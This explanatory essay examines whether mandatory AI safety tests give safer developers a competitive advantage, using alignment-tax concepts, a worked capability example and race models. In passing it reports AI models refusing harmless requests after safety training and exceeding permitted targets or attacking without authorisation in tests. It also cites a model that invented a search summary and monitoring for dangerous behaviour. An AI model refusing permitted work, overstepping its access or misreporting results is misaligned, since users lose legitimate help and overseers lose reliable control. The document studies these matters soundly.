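# The alignment-subsidy argument: do mandatory safety tests help safer AI systems win?

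## Background: safety costs, safety tests and competition between AI developers

The alignment-subsidy argument is about how competition between AI developers would change if they could release a new system only after it passed a safety test. People who make the argument expect such a rule to keep unsafe systems off the market and also to move customers and revenue towards developers who are good at making systems safe, because developers who are bad at it would have to spend more or wait longer to pass. That competitive gain is the "alignment subsidy". The phrase is rare, and most people who make the argument give it no name.

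Making an AI system safe takes money and time, so a developer that does less safety work may get to market first. The alignment-subsidy argument starts from this problem.

### Alignment and what it costs

The leading developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build general-purpose systems. A single trained model can answer questions, write software and work as an agent, carrying out long tasks with little supervision. Training gives a model tendencies as well as abilities, and developers cannot fully predict or control those tendencies. Alignment is the effort to give models the right tendencies.

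Researchers disagree about how to define alignment. One common definition is that an AI's goals and values match what its creators or operators intend. But *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) points out that scientists do not know what coherent goals or values today's systems have, if any. Much current research therefore uses a plainer working definition, "ensuring that AI behaves as intended." This leaves open whose intentions count. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) allows for those of developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole. A model that does exactly what a criminal asks behaves as that user intended, so developers also put safeguards around models, such as filters that block dangerous requests.

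The alignment tax is the extra cost, delay or lost performance that comes from making an AI system safe, compared with an equally advanced system that is not. The EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, credits the alignment researcher Paul Christiano with distinguishing between getting developers to accept this tax, through persuasion or coordination, and finding methods that reduce it. A mandatory safety test is mainly a way of getting developers to accept it.

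In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Jan Leike, an alignment researcher then at OpenAI, divided the alignment tax into three kinds. One is the performance tax, which means that the aligned model does worse at some task than the unaligned one did. Leike proposes to measure this loss by how much more computing the aligned model needs to catch up. If it has to produce two answers to every question and keep the better one, it needs twice as much computing to run, which is a tax of 100%. Users of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 model faced a cruder performance tax. Anthropic explains in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* that it launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked and sent the blocked requests to a less capable model. The company knew this would frustrate legitimate biologists but accepted the loss because misuse could be catastrophic.

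A development tax consists of the effort and money that go into alignment, such as researchers' time, computing and payments to people who rate a model's answers. OpenAI gave an example in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The company runs automated monitors that check its most advanced models for dangerous behaviour during training and evaluation. It estimated that this monitoring uses roughly one unit of computing for every five used to run the monitored models.

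The last of Leike's taxes is delay, which he calls a time-to-deployment tax. OpenAI spent about nine months collecting examples, training and checking to turn the raw GPT-3 model into one that followed instructions. By the time Leike wrote, the company could do the same job in about three months by reusing much of the data and code. He did not expect the process to stay that fast, because sufficiently capable models will need new alignment techniques.

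A developer can sometimes trade one safety cost for another. Anthropic's *Fable 5 fallback billing guide* describes the model's safeguards as deliberately conservative and as a way to release it sooner for uses outside biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic accepted weaker performance in those two fields to shorten the delay for other uses.

The tax can also be negative. In a comparison run by Leike's colleagues, people preferred the answers of a small model trained to follow instructions to those of the raw GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. More recently, OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model handles unsafe requests better than its predecessor and also refuses fewer harmless ones. When safety and usefulness go together like this, developers have a commercial reason to invest without being required to. The alignment-subsidy argument is about the rest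 of safety work, which costs developers more than they can recover from customers. How large that part is, and how much it differs between developers, is an empirical question.

### Why the tax matters under competition

Suppose several companies have equally capable models, and one does more alignment work than the others. If this makes its model worse at some task, customers who care about that task have a reason to move to a competitor. If it raises development costs, the company has to charge more or earn less. If it delays the release, competitors sell first. Leike thought that even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive in such a market, since customers who connect to a model through software can easily switch suppliers. He limited his claim that companies cannot bear significant alignment taxes to markets where nobody enforces universal alignment standards.

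Leike's example was image generation. OpenAI launched DALL·E 2 with cautious restrictions that interfered with some legitimate uses. Two competitors, Stable Diffusion and Midjourney, launched with fewer restrictions and reached more users. This is suggestive at best, and Leike himself calls it only a correlation. The products also differed in other ways. For example, anyone could download Stable Diffusion for free, which would probably have made it popular under any safety policy.

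Bengio and colleagues note that many potential harms from AI fall on third parties. If unsafe systems harmed only their buyers, buyers would learn to avoid them, and competition would be less of a problem. But when someone uses an image generator to make fake sexual pictures of a real person, the victim is neither the seller nor the customer. Other harms are spread thinly over many people, arrive late or are hard to trace to one product. Economists call this a market failure, because a developer who skips safety work keeps all of the savings and bears only part of the damage.

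*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), which models AI development as a race, lists competitive underinvestment in safety among the mechanisms already familiar in economics. In theory, however, competition can also raise spending on safety at one point in the supply chain while incentives at another point remain too weak. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models a company that supplies a language model to competing firms, which build products on it. The supplier may invest too little in safety because it does not receive the full value of what it creates, but the firms that compete for the final customers generally invest more than would maximise the industry's profit.

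Two AI developers have evidently accepted some delay for safety without a law that demands it. This complicates the simplest version of the argument, in which nobody accepts the tax voluntarily. In September 2026 OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which its head of safety systems said "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). Two months later Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

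It is less clear how far this restraint would extend. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, observed that some users responded to OpenAI's delay by promising to switch to Anthropic's models. Such promises are weak evidence of what customers will do, but they show the threat a cautious company faces. Jackson also expected the trailing companies, Google, SpaceXAI and Meta, to have strong incentives to push past safety concerns and release their latest models. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted in August that OpenAI and Anthropic had both slowed some releases, but that neither was stopping. Each company chooses how large an alignment tax to accept, and has to guess what its rivals will choose.

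### Testing what a system can do and how it behaves

A rule that rewards safety needs some way to measure it, but many well-known AI tests measure capability, which is how much a system can do. OpenAI's tests for hacking ability are an example. The company uses the label "Critical" for a model that could, among other things, find unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems and build working attacks on them without human help. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out this level for its upcoming Astra model. It had placed earlier models one level lower, at "High". Such a result helps show how much damage a model could do, but not whether the model would do it or whether anyone could make it do so.

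A safety test checks whether a system behaves safely or whether its safeguards are adequate. Researchers often call a model's behavioural tendencies "propensities", as distinct from its abilities. In *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, Tidler, Prunty and colleagues (2026) argue that propensities and abilities need different kinds of measurement. More ability generally means more success at a task, whereas a tendency can be too strong or too weak. A model with too little caution might delete a user's files without asking, and one with too much might refuse to touch them.

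OpenAI described one behavioural test when it launched *GPT-6 Astra*. The test gave models a difficult or impossible task and checked whether they would go beyond the target they had permission to work on. The older GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, did so in 48% of cases, and GPT-6 Astra did so in none. To test safeguards instead, testers might try to get a disguised dangerous biology question past the filters around Fable 5.

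A safety score on its own can still mislead, because a weak system may look safe only because it can do little harm. In a hypothetical test with 100 tasks, a model could finish each task faster by breaking into a server that it has no permission to use. A weak model tries to break in 30 times and always fails, while a strong model tries 4 times and always succeeds. If the testers count only successful break-ins, the weak model gets a perfect score and the strong one does not. With better hacking skills and the same habits, the weak model would probably become the more dangerous of the two. Counting attempts would fix the problem here, but not for a model so weak that it never notices the server.

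More capable models are not always less safe, or always safer. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests how readily models use harmful tools in areas such as biology and cyberattack, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between its safety scores and a popular measure of general language ability. Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the most capable models in the comparison, showed one of the strongest tendencies towards harmful behaviour, while Claude 4 Sonnet, also highly capable, showed a much weaker tendency than most models ranked above it. These models are now old, and general language ability is an imperfect measure of the ability to do harm. But the finding is relevant to the alignment-subsidy argument, which requires developers with about equally capable systems to differ in safety, because otherwise a test would have no safer developer to favour.

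It therefore makes sense to compare systems at the same capability level. A safety bar is the result that a system of a given capability level must reach on safety tests before its developer may release it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* contains a voluntary version, in which the company commits not to deploy a model that reaches the High capability level until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. Under an arrangement like this, the capability test determines which requirements apply, and the safety test determines whether the system meets them. A system that can do little harm may face no safety bar.

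### Publishing a result and having to pass

A government could require safety tests and publish the results without requiring anyone to pass. This would affect competition quite differently than a mandatory pass mark would.

The day before Jackson's article appeared, the UK government's AI Security Institute published its findings on GPT-6 Astra. In simulations, the model had carried out unauthorised attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. The same model never exceeded its permitted target in OpenAI's own test, so the result can depend a good deal on which test a regulator picks. GPT-6 Astra was already on the market, and publishing the findings did not by itself remove it. Poor results on alignment tests did stop a planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra, but only because OpenAI decided that they should. Jackson thought the decision was probably right but objected to a private company making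 it. He wanted governments to assess models and decide whether they are safe enough to release. As of February 2026, Bengio and colleagues knew of no established mechanism for checking such decisions by developers before release.

Publishing test results changes a developer's position only if somebody acts on them. Customers might leave, or investors might worry. But customers who would suffer none of the harm have little reason to leave, which was the original source of the problem. A requirement to pass the test does not depend on their reaction, because a developer cannot sell a system until it passes, however cheap or capable it is.

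When no safety test is required, a developer who skips safety work may ship sooner, charge less or offer a more capable product. A mandatory test may force that developer to do the work anyway, perhaps late and with less experience than a rival who has been doing it for years. The requirement could reverse the advantage of skipping safety work or only reduce it.

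## The argument step by step, and who has made it

A mandatory safety test favours developers who are good at safety only if several conditions all hold, and a rule can fail to meet any one of them.

### The premises

1. Making an AI system safe costs money, time or performance.
2. Some developers can reach a given level of safety more cheaply than others.
3. The safety test tracks safety, so safer systems tend to pass and less safe ones tend to fail.
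4. The bar binds the less safe developer, whose system would fail without further safety work.
5. The less safe developer cannot avoid the bar.
6. Therefore the bar costs the less safe developer more than it costs the safer one, and the safer developer gains ground.

The conclusion is only about a change in relative position. The safer developer may gain ground and still be behind.

The effect of a safety bar depends on the size of the alignment tax. *Alignment tax*, an entry on the discussion site LessWrong, describes the two extremes. With no tax, aligning a system doesn't reduce its performance, so nobody has a reason to release an unaligned one and a safety bar would change little. With the maximum tax, aligning a system removes all of its performance, so a bar would leave developers with nothing worth selling. The actual tax is probably somewhere in between.

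Some evidence suggests that developers differ in how safe their models are. *AI has been a race to the bottom towards alignment*, from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a US think tank, discusses audits by Petri, an automated agent that looks for misbehaviour in AI models. Over 2025, models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI became substantially more aligned, but xAI's did not follow the same pattern. However, these audits show how the models behaved, while the premise is about how much it costs developers to make models behave well. A developer with poor results may find safety difficult or may not have tried hard.

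The test also has to distinguish safe systems from unsafe ones. If an unsafe system passes, its developer avoids the cost of making it safe, and the safer developer gains nothing from the rule.

The effect also depends on how strict the standard is. If both developers already meet it, neither has to change anything, and if it is so strict that neither can meet it, being somewhat better at safety is worth little. Holden Karnofsky, who led the 2026 rewriting of Anthropic's voluntary safety policy, expects in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that it will be much easier for regulation to require practices that developers already carry out than practices that nobody carries out yet. If regulators copy the most careful developer, that developer can meet the standard with almost no extra effort. If they require only what every developer already does, no developer has to change anything.

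A developer may be able to avoid the bar without breaking any law. *Safety standards*, a proposal for an AI regulator, describes rules that require particular safety checks for any system with a particular dangerous capability. Such rules give developers a reason to make a system look less capable than it is. The proposal includes bounties for auditors who bring out the capability. It also recommends measuring capability by an unambiguous procedure, such as testing whether the system beats all the human teams in a well-known hacking competition.

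Karnofsky felt this kind of pressure inside Anthropic. Under the company's old policy, declaring that a model had certain capabilities would have required a pause or slowdown. He describes enormous pressure to declare that the models lacked those capabilities, although he does not think the company made unreasonable decisions. A company facing a legal ban on release would presumably feel at least as much pressure.

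### A worked example

Suppose developers A and B each have 100 units to spend on a new system, and every unit they do not spend on safety buys one unit of capability. If A spends 20 on safety and B spends nothing, A's system has a capability of 80 and B's has 100.

The government now sets a safety bar at the level A has already reached. A passes with no further work. B has neglected safety and must spend 30 to reach the bar, so its capability falls to 70, which is 10 below A's.

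The change follows a simple rule:

*Change in A's lead = B's compliance cost − A's lost safety premium − A's own extra cost*

The safety premium is what A earned because customers saw its system as safer. A may lose some of it once B has passed the same test. A's own extra cost includes paying testers and writing reports. The lost premium and the extra cost are both zero here, so the change is 30 − 0 − 0 = 30, which takes A from 20 behind to 10 ahead. If A lost a premium worth 12 and spent 5 on reports, it would gain only 13.

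Now suppose B can comply by spending 10. Its capability falls to 90, and its lead over A shrinks from 20 to 10. The table adds a case in which B must spend exactly as much as A did.

| Case | A's capability | B's capability | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety bar | 80 | 100 | −20 |
| B complies for 30 | 80 | 70 | +10 |
| B complies for 20 | 80 | 80 | 0 |
| B complies for 10 | 80 | 90 | −10 |

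A gains ground on the other developer in every case with a bar. But with equal budgets, and leaving aside the premium and the reports, A ends up ahead only if it spends less in total than the other developer to reach the bar.

The example also separates willingness to do safety work from skill at it. If B has to spend 30 to comply, the first 20 matches what A spent to reach the same level of safety, and only removes the advantage B had from skipping the work. B spends the other 10 because it is worse at safety work, and that 10 puts A ahead. If B can comply for 10, it was better at safety work than A all along but had not done it. A still gains ground in that case, but the gain rewards its willingness rather than its skill.

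Real developers have unequal budgets, and a large difference can outweigh the effect. If B had 150 units to spend and needed 30 to comply, A would go from 70 behind to 40 behind. The gap would still shrink by 30, but customers who buy the most capable system would choose B either way. Compliance may also delay B instead of reducing its capability. A would then have the market to itself for some months, and how much A gains from this depends on how quickly customers can switch once B arrives.

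A cost that falls equally on both developers does not affect the result. If each has to pay 5 for outside testing, B's compliance cost rises from 30 to 35 and A's from 0 to 5, so A's lead still changes by 30. The total cost of a testing regime therefore indicates very little about which developer it favours.

### What it would mean for safer systems to win

People who hope that safety tests will help safer AI systems win may mean different things by "win." They may want safer companies to gain market share, or safer models on the market regardless of who makes them. They may also want safer techniques to attract investment because developers need those techniques to pass the tests.

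One of these outcomes can happen without the other. When B gives up 10 points of capability to comply, A, the company that volunteered for safety, still trails. But B has replaced its unsafe system with a safe one that has a capability of 90. For the public, this is arguably better than the case in which B gives up 30 points, since B's system is equally safe in both cases and more useful in this one.

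Investment in safety techniques can even work against the safer company. Suppose B would need 30 to comply by its own methods, and an outside supplier offers a technique that cuts this to 10. B should be willing to pay up to 20 for it. Without the bar, B would have paid nothing, so the bar has created a market for safety research. However, the less B spends to comply, the less A gains from the bar. If A had invented the technique and published it for free, B would comply for 10 and retake the lead.

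A safety bar can also improve safety without shifting competition. Suppose both developers start below the bar and each spends 15 to reach it. Both systems become safer, but the gap between the companies stays the same. The word "subsidy" refers to a competitive gain that comes only from selection, where the bar moves business from one developer to another. Someone who cares mainly about preventing harm might be content with general improvement, and would then need fewer of the premises. For example, it would not matter whether developers' costs differ, as long as the test tracks safety and nobody can avoid it.

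Safety sometimes improves across the industry without a mandatory bar. *Don't rely on a race to the top* describes how customers' complaints about unreliable models push companies to fix them quickly, and how one company's fix pushes its rivals to find their own. But the essay distinguishes creating pressure to be safer from making sure that nobody acts unsafely. The 2025 audits illustrate the difference, since three large developers improved together while xAI did not improve with them. A mandatory bar matters most for developers like xAI that ordinary competition has not pushed to improve.

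### Where the idea appears in alignment writing

Writers on alignment have made several parts of this argument, mostly while discussing how to reduce catastrophic risk. Few focused on which company would gain.

The argument starts from the alignment tax. Wiktionary's *alignment tax* dates the term to an August 2019 talk in which Paul Christiano credited the idea to the AI researcher and writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. Christiano distinguished paying the tax from reducing it, which gave policy work a clear role. A comment on *AI alignment landscape* (2019), his post accompanying the talk, describes one branch of strategy and policy work as improving our ability to pay such taxes. But the distinction concerns whether somebody pays, not whether those who pay willingly gain on those who have to be forced.

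In a responsible scaling policy, a developer states what level of capability it can handle safely and what protections it would need before going further. Christiano (2023) later estimated, in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, that a very good policy of this kind, implemented effectively, might cut risk tenfold. He did not think voluntary policies could replace regulation, because some developers would probably not adopt them and oversight would probably be inadequate. He suggested that governments might require developers to add protective measures before training models larger than the existing ones. This is an argument for making protective measures mandatory, but Christiano bases it on the size of the risk and makes no prediction about market share.

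In a 2023 talk, Beth Barnes, whose organisation METR tests AI models for dangerous abilities, gave two main reasons why someone might build a catastrophically dangerous system. They might wrongly believe it was safe, or know it was risky and go ahead because they expected somebody else to do something dangerous anyway. Good tests would correct the mistaken belief. An agreed standard would relieve the competitive pressure, since a developer would know that its rivals had accepted the same limits. In the example, A could keep spending 20 on safety without worrying that B was spending nothing. This claim about standards is weaker than the subsidy argument, because it requires only that A stop losing ground through its caution.

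The tests Barnes described could not have produced a subsidy at that stage. Her group gave language models simple tools and checked whether they could do things like copy themselves to a new server. In one demonstration, a model searched a file, got a blank result, and then made up a summary of the matches. Barnes explained that the models of the time were safe only because they were incapable, not because they would refuse. A careless developer's model would pass such a test as easily as a careful developer's if both were weak enough. She expected alignment to become part of the case for safety later, once models could do real damage.

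Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, came closer to the subsidy argument in the same year. He proposed requiring developers to predict their own model's behaviour before releasing it. The government would supply new pieces of text, and the developers would state how likely the model was to continue each one with particular words. They could not run the model to find out, and they could use helper AIs only if they could predict those AIs' outputs to the same standard. The average error of their predictions would have to stay below a fixed limit.

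Turner argued that this would tax unpredictability, which currently carries no penalty. A developer would make a model less predictable only if the benefit outweighed the extra difficulty of getting approval. Companies seeking profit would therefore invest in predicting and understanding their models, which Turner regarded as real alignment research. Turner thus explained clearly how a test could steer investment towards safer techniques. The argument also implies that a company that understood its models better would get approval sooner, although Turner did not work out what would happen to its rivals.

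The proposal shows how much depends on the design of the test. Turner doubted that developers could pass it even for a tiny language model with 6.3 million parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. A test that hard would stop every developer for a long time. Turner welcomed this, but it would leave no safer developer to pull ahead. He also noticed that the test would favour models with smaller vocabularies, which are easier to predict but no safer. In June 2023 he stopped treating a pass as sufficient grounds for releasing a powerful model. He later withdrew his endorsement because he no longer believed that the first stage of training, on large amounts of text, produces deceptive models. He changed his mind about how dangerous such models are, so the reasoning about incentives could still be right.

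Karnofsky's 2023 writing on what he called standards and monitoring is the most comprehensive. He imagined a rough, voluntary standard for any model that seemed able to copy itself and survive on the internet without help. A company could not deploy such a model, or train a much larger one, without strong assurances of security and alignment. Several leading companies would sign up, and those that refused would have worse reputations and more trouble attracting staff and customers.

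Karnofsky thought that even a standard companies could game would make it more attractive to do well with less capable models while investing seriously in alignment. It could also create a large financial reward for anyone, inside or outside the AI companies, who found an attractive approach to alignment. Governments might later write the standard into law and enforce it. He expected this to slow everyone down and greatly increase spending on alignment. If that spending achieved little, he thought deliberately limited AI systems might become competitive instead.

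This account covers several kinds of winning, but careful companies gain market share mainly because staff and customers avoid careless ones, which depends on people caring about a company's reputation for safety. In the subsidy argument, the careless company loses market share because it has to pay for safety work, whether or not anyone cares how it behaves.

### Why voluntary standards can hold back cautious developers

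Karnofsky also recognised in 2023 that standards might slow the more careful companies and let the less careful ones overtake them, which he called a serious risk. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) raises the same problem, describing a world in which cautious developers slow down while incautious ones "move forward as fast as they can."

In the example, suppose researchers discover that advanced systems need another safeguard, which lowers a system's capability by 10. If adoption is voluntary and only A adopts it, A's capability falls from 80 to 70 while B's stays at 100, so A is now 30 behind instead of 20. The gap may then widen by itself, since more capable models attract more investment and are more useful for developing the next generation. On this view, safety research can backfire when regulation is weak, because each new safeguard holds back only the careful companies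 and makes it more and more likely that a careless one leads.

A mandatory bar is meant to break this pattern. If the law requires the new safeguard, B has to adopt it too. In the case where B had already spent 30 to comply, A ends up with a capability of 70 and B with 60, so A keeps its lead of 10. Safety research no longer puts the companies that take it seriously at a disadvantage. *The case for mandatory pre-deployment safety audits* describes the problem in similar terms, saying that companies can already see risk growing in their own systems but cannot act on it alone without losing ground to competitors.

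METR's remedy in 2023 was an escape clause. A company could continue to develop more capable systems despite its policy if it believed that other developers posed an unacceptably high risk and it had exhausted the alternatives, including lobbying hard for regulation. It would have to tell its employees, board and the authorities that it was doing so and that its work was no longer safe. This would limit the competitive damage to A, but only by letting A lower its standards. A mandatory bar is more attractive if it works, because A can stay competitive without becoming less safe.

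The weak point of the uneven-adoption argument is its assumption that caution makes a company much slower. Anthropic's experience is mixed on this, but at least some of its voluntary safety work was manageable and spread to competitors. It committed to stronger safeguards in 2023 and activated them for relevant models in May 2025, mainly to stop people from making chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic (2026) reports that it did this alone, with a reasonable burden on its operations. It also reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within a few months of its first one.

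Anthropic did not expect this to last. Protecting a model against theft by the most capable states, for example, might be impossible without government help. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, the company had originally committed to pausing development if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level of capability. It dropped this commitment in February 2026. Its policy now separates what the company will do regardless of what others do from what it recommends for the whole industry. GovAI identifies a collective action problem as the main justification. The risk depends on what every leading developer does, and Anthropic argued that slowing down would only make it fall behind.

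The new policy contains a short version of the uneven-adoption argument. Anthropic warns that if one company paused while others carried on without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace." Anthropic states in the same passage that this situation had not yet arisen, so the warning is a forecast, and the company had a commercial interest in being released from its promise. Other companies seem to share the concern. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no single AI company could slow down unless regulators were involved.

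Karnofsky went further and predicted that such a policy would not cause any leading AI company to slow its development significantly on its own. He thought some companies not far behind the leaders would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity. The delays at OpenAI and Anthropic later in 2026 do not really test whether companies would slow development, because a company can hold back a release while still working on the next system.

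### From a level playing field to an advantage

In public debate about regulation, people usually claim that rules create a level playing field. Anthropic used the phrase when it endorsed SB 53, a California law on advanced AI. It warned that without the law, companies with increasingly powerful models might face growing incentives to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes to compete. A press release from the California State Senate likewise describes the bill as turning the companies' voluntary commitments into law "to establish a level playing field."

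A level playing field is the case where B complies for 20, so both companies pay the same amount for the same safety and finish equal. The subsidy argument goes further, since it implies that a company with better safety skills will come out ahead. SB 53 is also a weak example of either effect, because Anthropic praises its transparency requirements, which a company can meet without reaching a particular level of safety.

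None of these writers uses the phrase "alignment subsidy", and it has no well-known first use. Some similar terms mean different things. *Discovering alignment windfalls reduces AI risk* uses "alignment windfalls" for safety work that also makes a product more valuable, so companies have a reason to do it even without a rule. *Roles for third parties in promoting safe AI innovation* considers an actual subsidy. An outside auditor would examine developers' spending plans, and developers whose plans met a safety threshold would receive a discount on all their spending. Developers that didn't qualify could still release their systems. Under a mandatory safety test, nobody receives a payment, and the safer developer benefits only because the test imposes costs on its rivals.

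The most direct statement that safety rules give some companies an advantage is in *When AI Safety Becomes a Competitive Moat*, an essay criticizing a framework that Anthropic has proposed for regulating advanced AI. The framework would apply to models trained with more than a set amount of computing, if their developer earns over $500 million a year from AI or spends over $1 billion a year on AI research. These developers would have to undergo outside evaluation and report regularly, and courts could fine them or pause future releases. The essay objects that an established company's existing safety apparatus would become a legal requirement for everyone who wants to compete at the frontier.

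This is the same mechanism as in the example, with Anthropic as A, which would have most of the work already done, and a newcomer as B. Supporters and critics of safety tests can therefore agree about who gains but disagree about whether the gain is deserved. The bar rewards safety if B's compliance cost is high because its system is dangerous and difficult to fix. But if the cost is high because B has no compliance department, the bar rewards being large and established, even if B's system is just as safe as A's.

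## What it costs different developers to meet the bar

In the worked example, how much A gains on B depends mainly on B's compliance cost. A developer who is good at safety should, almost by definition, be able to reach a given bar more cheaply than one who is bad at it, but the cost also depends on how capable the system is, which safety methods the developer can copy from others, and how large the developer is.

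### A model of safety spending in a race

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model a race to build a powerful AI system. Each developer buys computing power and splits it between performance, which improves its chance of winning, and safety, which reduces the chance of a disaster that would hurt every developer. Two equations describe what a developer gets for its computing:

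*performance = skill at performance × (computing spent on performance)^β*

*safety = skill at safety × (computing spent on safety)^α ÷ performance^θ*

Safety here means the odds of avoiding a disaster, so a safety of 10 means odds of ten to one, or about a 91% chance of avoiding one. The exponents α and β describe how well safety and performance respond to extra computing.

The exponent θ describes how much harder it is to make a system safe as it becomes more capable. If spending on safety stays the same, a 1% rise in performance reduces safety by about θ%, so the performance elasticity of safety is −θ. If θ is 1, for example, doubling performance halves safety. If θ is negative, better performance makes safety easier to achieve. Jensen and colleagues suggest that this might happen where only safe products perform well in the market, as with self-driving cars.

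The paper does not calculate the cost of passing a safety test, but its second equation implies one. Suppose α is 0.5, as in one of its illustrations, so that safety grows with the square root of computing. A developer with half its rival's skill at safety then needs four times as much computing to bring an equally capable system up to the same bar. This supports the premise that skill at safety lowers the cost of compliance. But if θ is 1, a developer with the same skill as its rival and a system twice as capable also needs four times as much computing. The developer with the most capable system may therefore have the highest compliance cost, even if it is no worse at safety.

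Under the equations, a low alignment tax also may not stay low. If θ is greater than α/β, a developer that increases its computing for safety and for performance in the same proportion ends up with a less safe system. It would have to devote a growing share of its computing to safety to keep its system equally safe.

### When help for the safer developer backfires

Jensen and colleagues used the model to study what happens when one developer gets cheaper computing. A large enough discount could bring the chance of avoiding disaster arbitrarily close to 100%, because the favoured developer was so far ahead that it could concentrate on safety instead of performance. This result assumes that developers care about winning the race, and not about having a more capable system for its own sake.

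A modest discount is less reliable. In one set of simulations by Jensen and colleagues, two developers were equally skilled at safety, but the cautious one judged its difficulty correctly and the overconfident one underestimated it. Only the winner of the race could cause a disaster. The researchers compared the effects of giving half-price computing to each developer. Helping the cautious developer was safer when its rival thought safety was trivially easy, but helping the overconfident one was sometimes safer when their views were closer. The researchers conclude that helping a developer who is only somewhat more cautious than its rival often lowers overall safety.

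*Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, a plain-language summary of the research, explains that when a cautious developer gets help, its rival may take more risks to catch up. If the rival gets the help instead, the cautious developer compromises less on safety to keep up. This reasoning matters less if the rival sees almost no danger, because it presumably spends little on safety and so has little to cut. Helping such a rival mostly makes a reckless developer more likely to win.

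These results depend on the model's assumptions. If every developer can cause a disaster, whether or not it wins, helping the cautious one is not reliably better, even when the two disagree greatly. If "cautious" means expecting a disaster to be worse, helping the less cautious developer was often better. The claims come from solving the model numerically and were checked at selected values, so they are patterns in the simulations and not theorems.

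A mandatory safety test resembles a modest discount for the safer developer, because raising a rival's costs helps that developer in much the same way as lowering its own costs. If the two developers are nearly equally cautious, the model gives some reason to worry that the rival will respond by taking more risks. Unlike a discount, however, a test sets a minimum for the rival's safety, so the rival could cut only the safety work that the test doesn't measure, or take more risks with systems it hasn't released. The risk of backfiring is therefore greatest when the test is narrow.

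The model's developers differ in their skill at improving performance, their beliefs about safety, or how much they fear a disaster. None of the four main results covers a developer who is actually better at safety than its rival, which is the case that matters most for the alignment-subsidy argument.

The follow-up, *Roles for third parties in promoting safe AI innovation*, compares three policies that are more targeted than discounts on computing: subsidies that developers can spend only on safety research, subsidies for developers who can certify that they will reach a set level of safety, and penalties for those who fall short of it. All three generally did better than the discounts. The certification subsidies and the penalties could be significantly more effective than the research subsidies, both in cost and in the safety they produced.

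Certification subsidizes only developers that will reach the required level of safety after they receive the money, instead of picking the safer developer and helping it. A developer therefore can't collect a subsidy for its good record and then relax. Its rivals can qualify too, so they have a reason to become safer instead of more reckless. A mandatory test is closest to the penalty, because developers that fail are kept off the market. Developers might welcome a severe penalty if it convinced them that their rivals wouldn't cut corners. In this research, the required level of safety produces the benefit, and it could do so without giving the safer developer any advantage.

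### How large the alignment tax is now

*SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports some of the newest measurements of the performance lost to safety training. It compares different kinds of safety training on the same open models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Each model's average score on mathematics, coding and general knowledge was measured before and after the training. A model with 7 billion parameters scored 65.5 out of 100 before the training, and five existing methods lowered that score by between 2 and 5.6 points.

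Their own method lowered this model's performance by 0.7 points and raised its average safety score from 44 to 93. At each step of training, the method checks whether the change that would make the model safer would also make it worse at reasoning. If so, it removes only the conflicting part of the change. On a model with 14 billion parameters, average performance rose by half a point. On DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion, the score on a test of general knowledge fell by 1.3 points.

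Some of the tax reappeared as unnecessary refusals, though. One model was tested for this problem with harmless requests, many of which resembled harmful ones. It refused about 5% of them before safety training and 22% afterward, even with extra training to prevent such refusals. Without the extra training, it refused 48%. A mathematics score doesn't measure the performance customers lose when the model refuses their legitimate requests.

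Other researchers also dispute that safety must make models much less capable. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment where better safety came with larger losses of general ability, and notes that a slight loss remained even with methods to reduce it. But *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (2025) reports avoiding this loss with a low-compute form of training that adjusts only a small number of added parameters. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) found that adding artificial texts about AI behaviour to a model's original training data had only a marginal effect on general abilities. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of the evidence, recommends measuring safety and usefulness together instead of assuming that one must reduce the other.

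The financial cost of a safeguard can fall quickly. Anthropic uses filters called constitutional classifiers to stop people from tricking its models into giving dangerous information. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* reported that an early version needed 23.7% more computing than an unguarded model. Its *Next generation constitutional classifiers* reports that the new version needs only about 1% more, and the accompanying paper, *Constitutional Classifiers++*, reports that this version refuses only 0.05% of requests in ordinary use. By contrast, OpenAI's monitoring of its most advanced models still adds about 20%. The two safeguards do different jobs, but the figures suggest that an established safeguard can become cheap while a newer one remains expensive.

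Safety work still delays frontier models. Johnson (2026) reported on November 30 that Anthropic was delaying its latest model by six weeks to develop new protections. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he could extend the delay if progress was unsatisfactory by January. Beaumont reported that in September OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models until it was confident that it had additional safeguards. A pause in training may set a developer back more than a late release, since it can also delay later models. Both companies were applying their own standards, so these delays don't show how long a legal bar would have held them up. A six-week delay hurts a developer much more if its nearest rival is one month behind than if that rival is a year behind.

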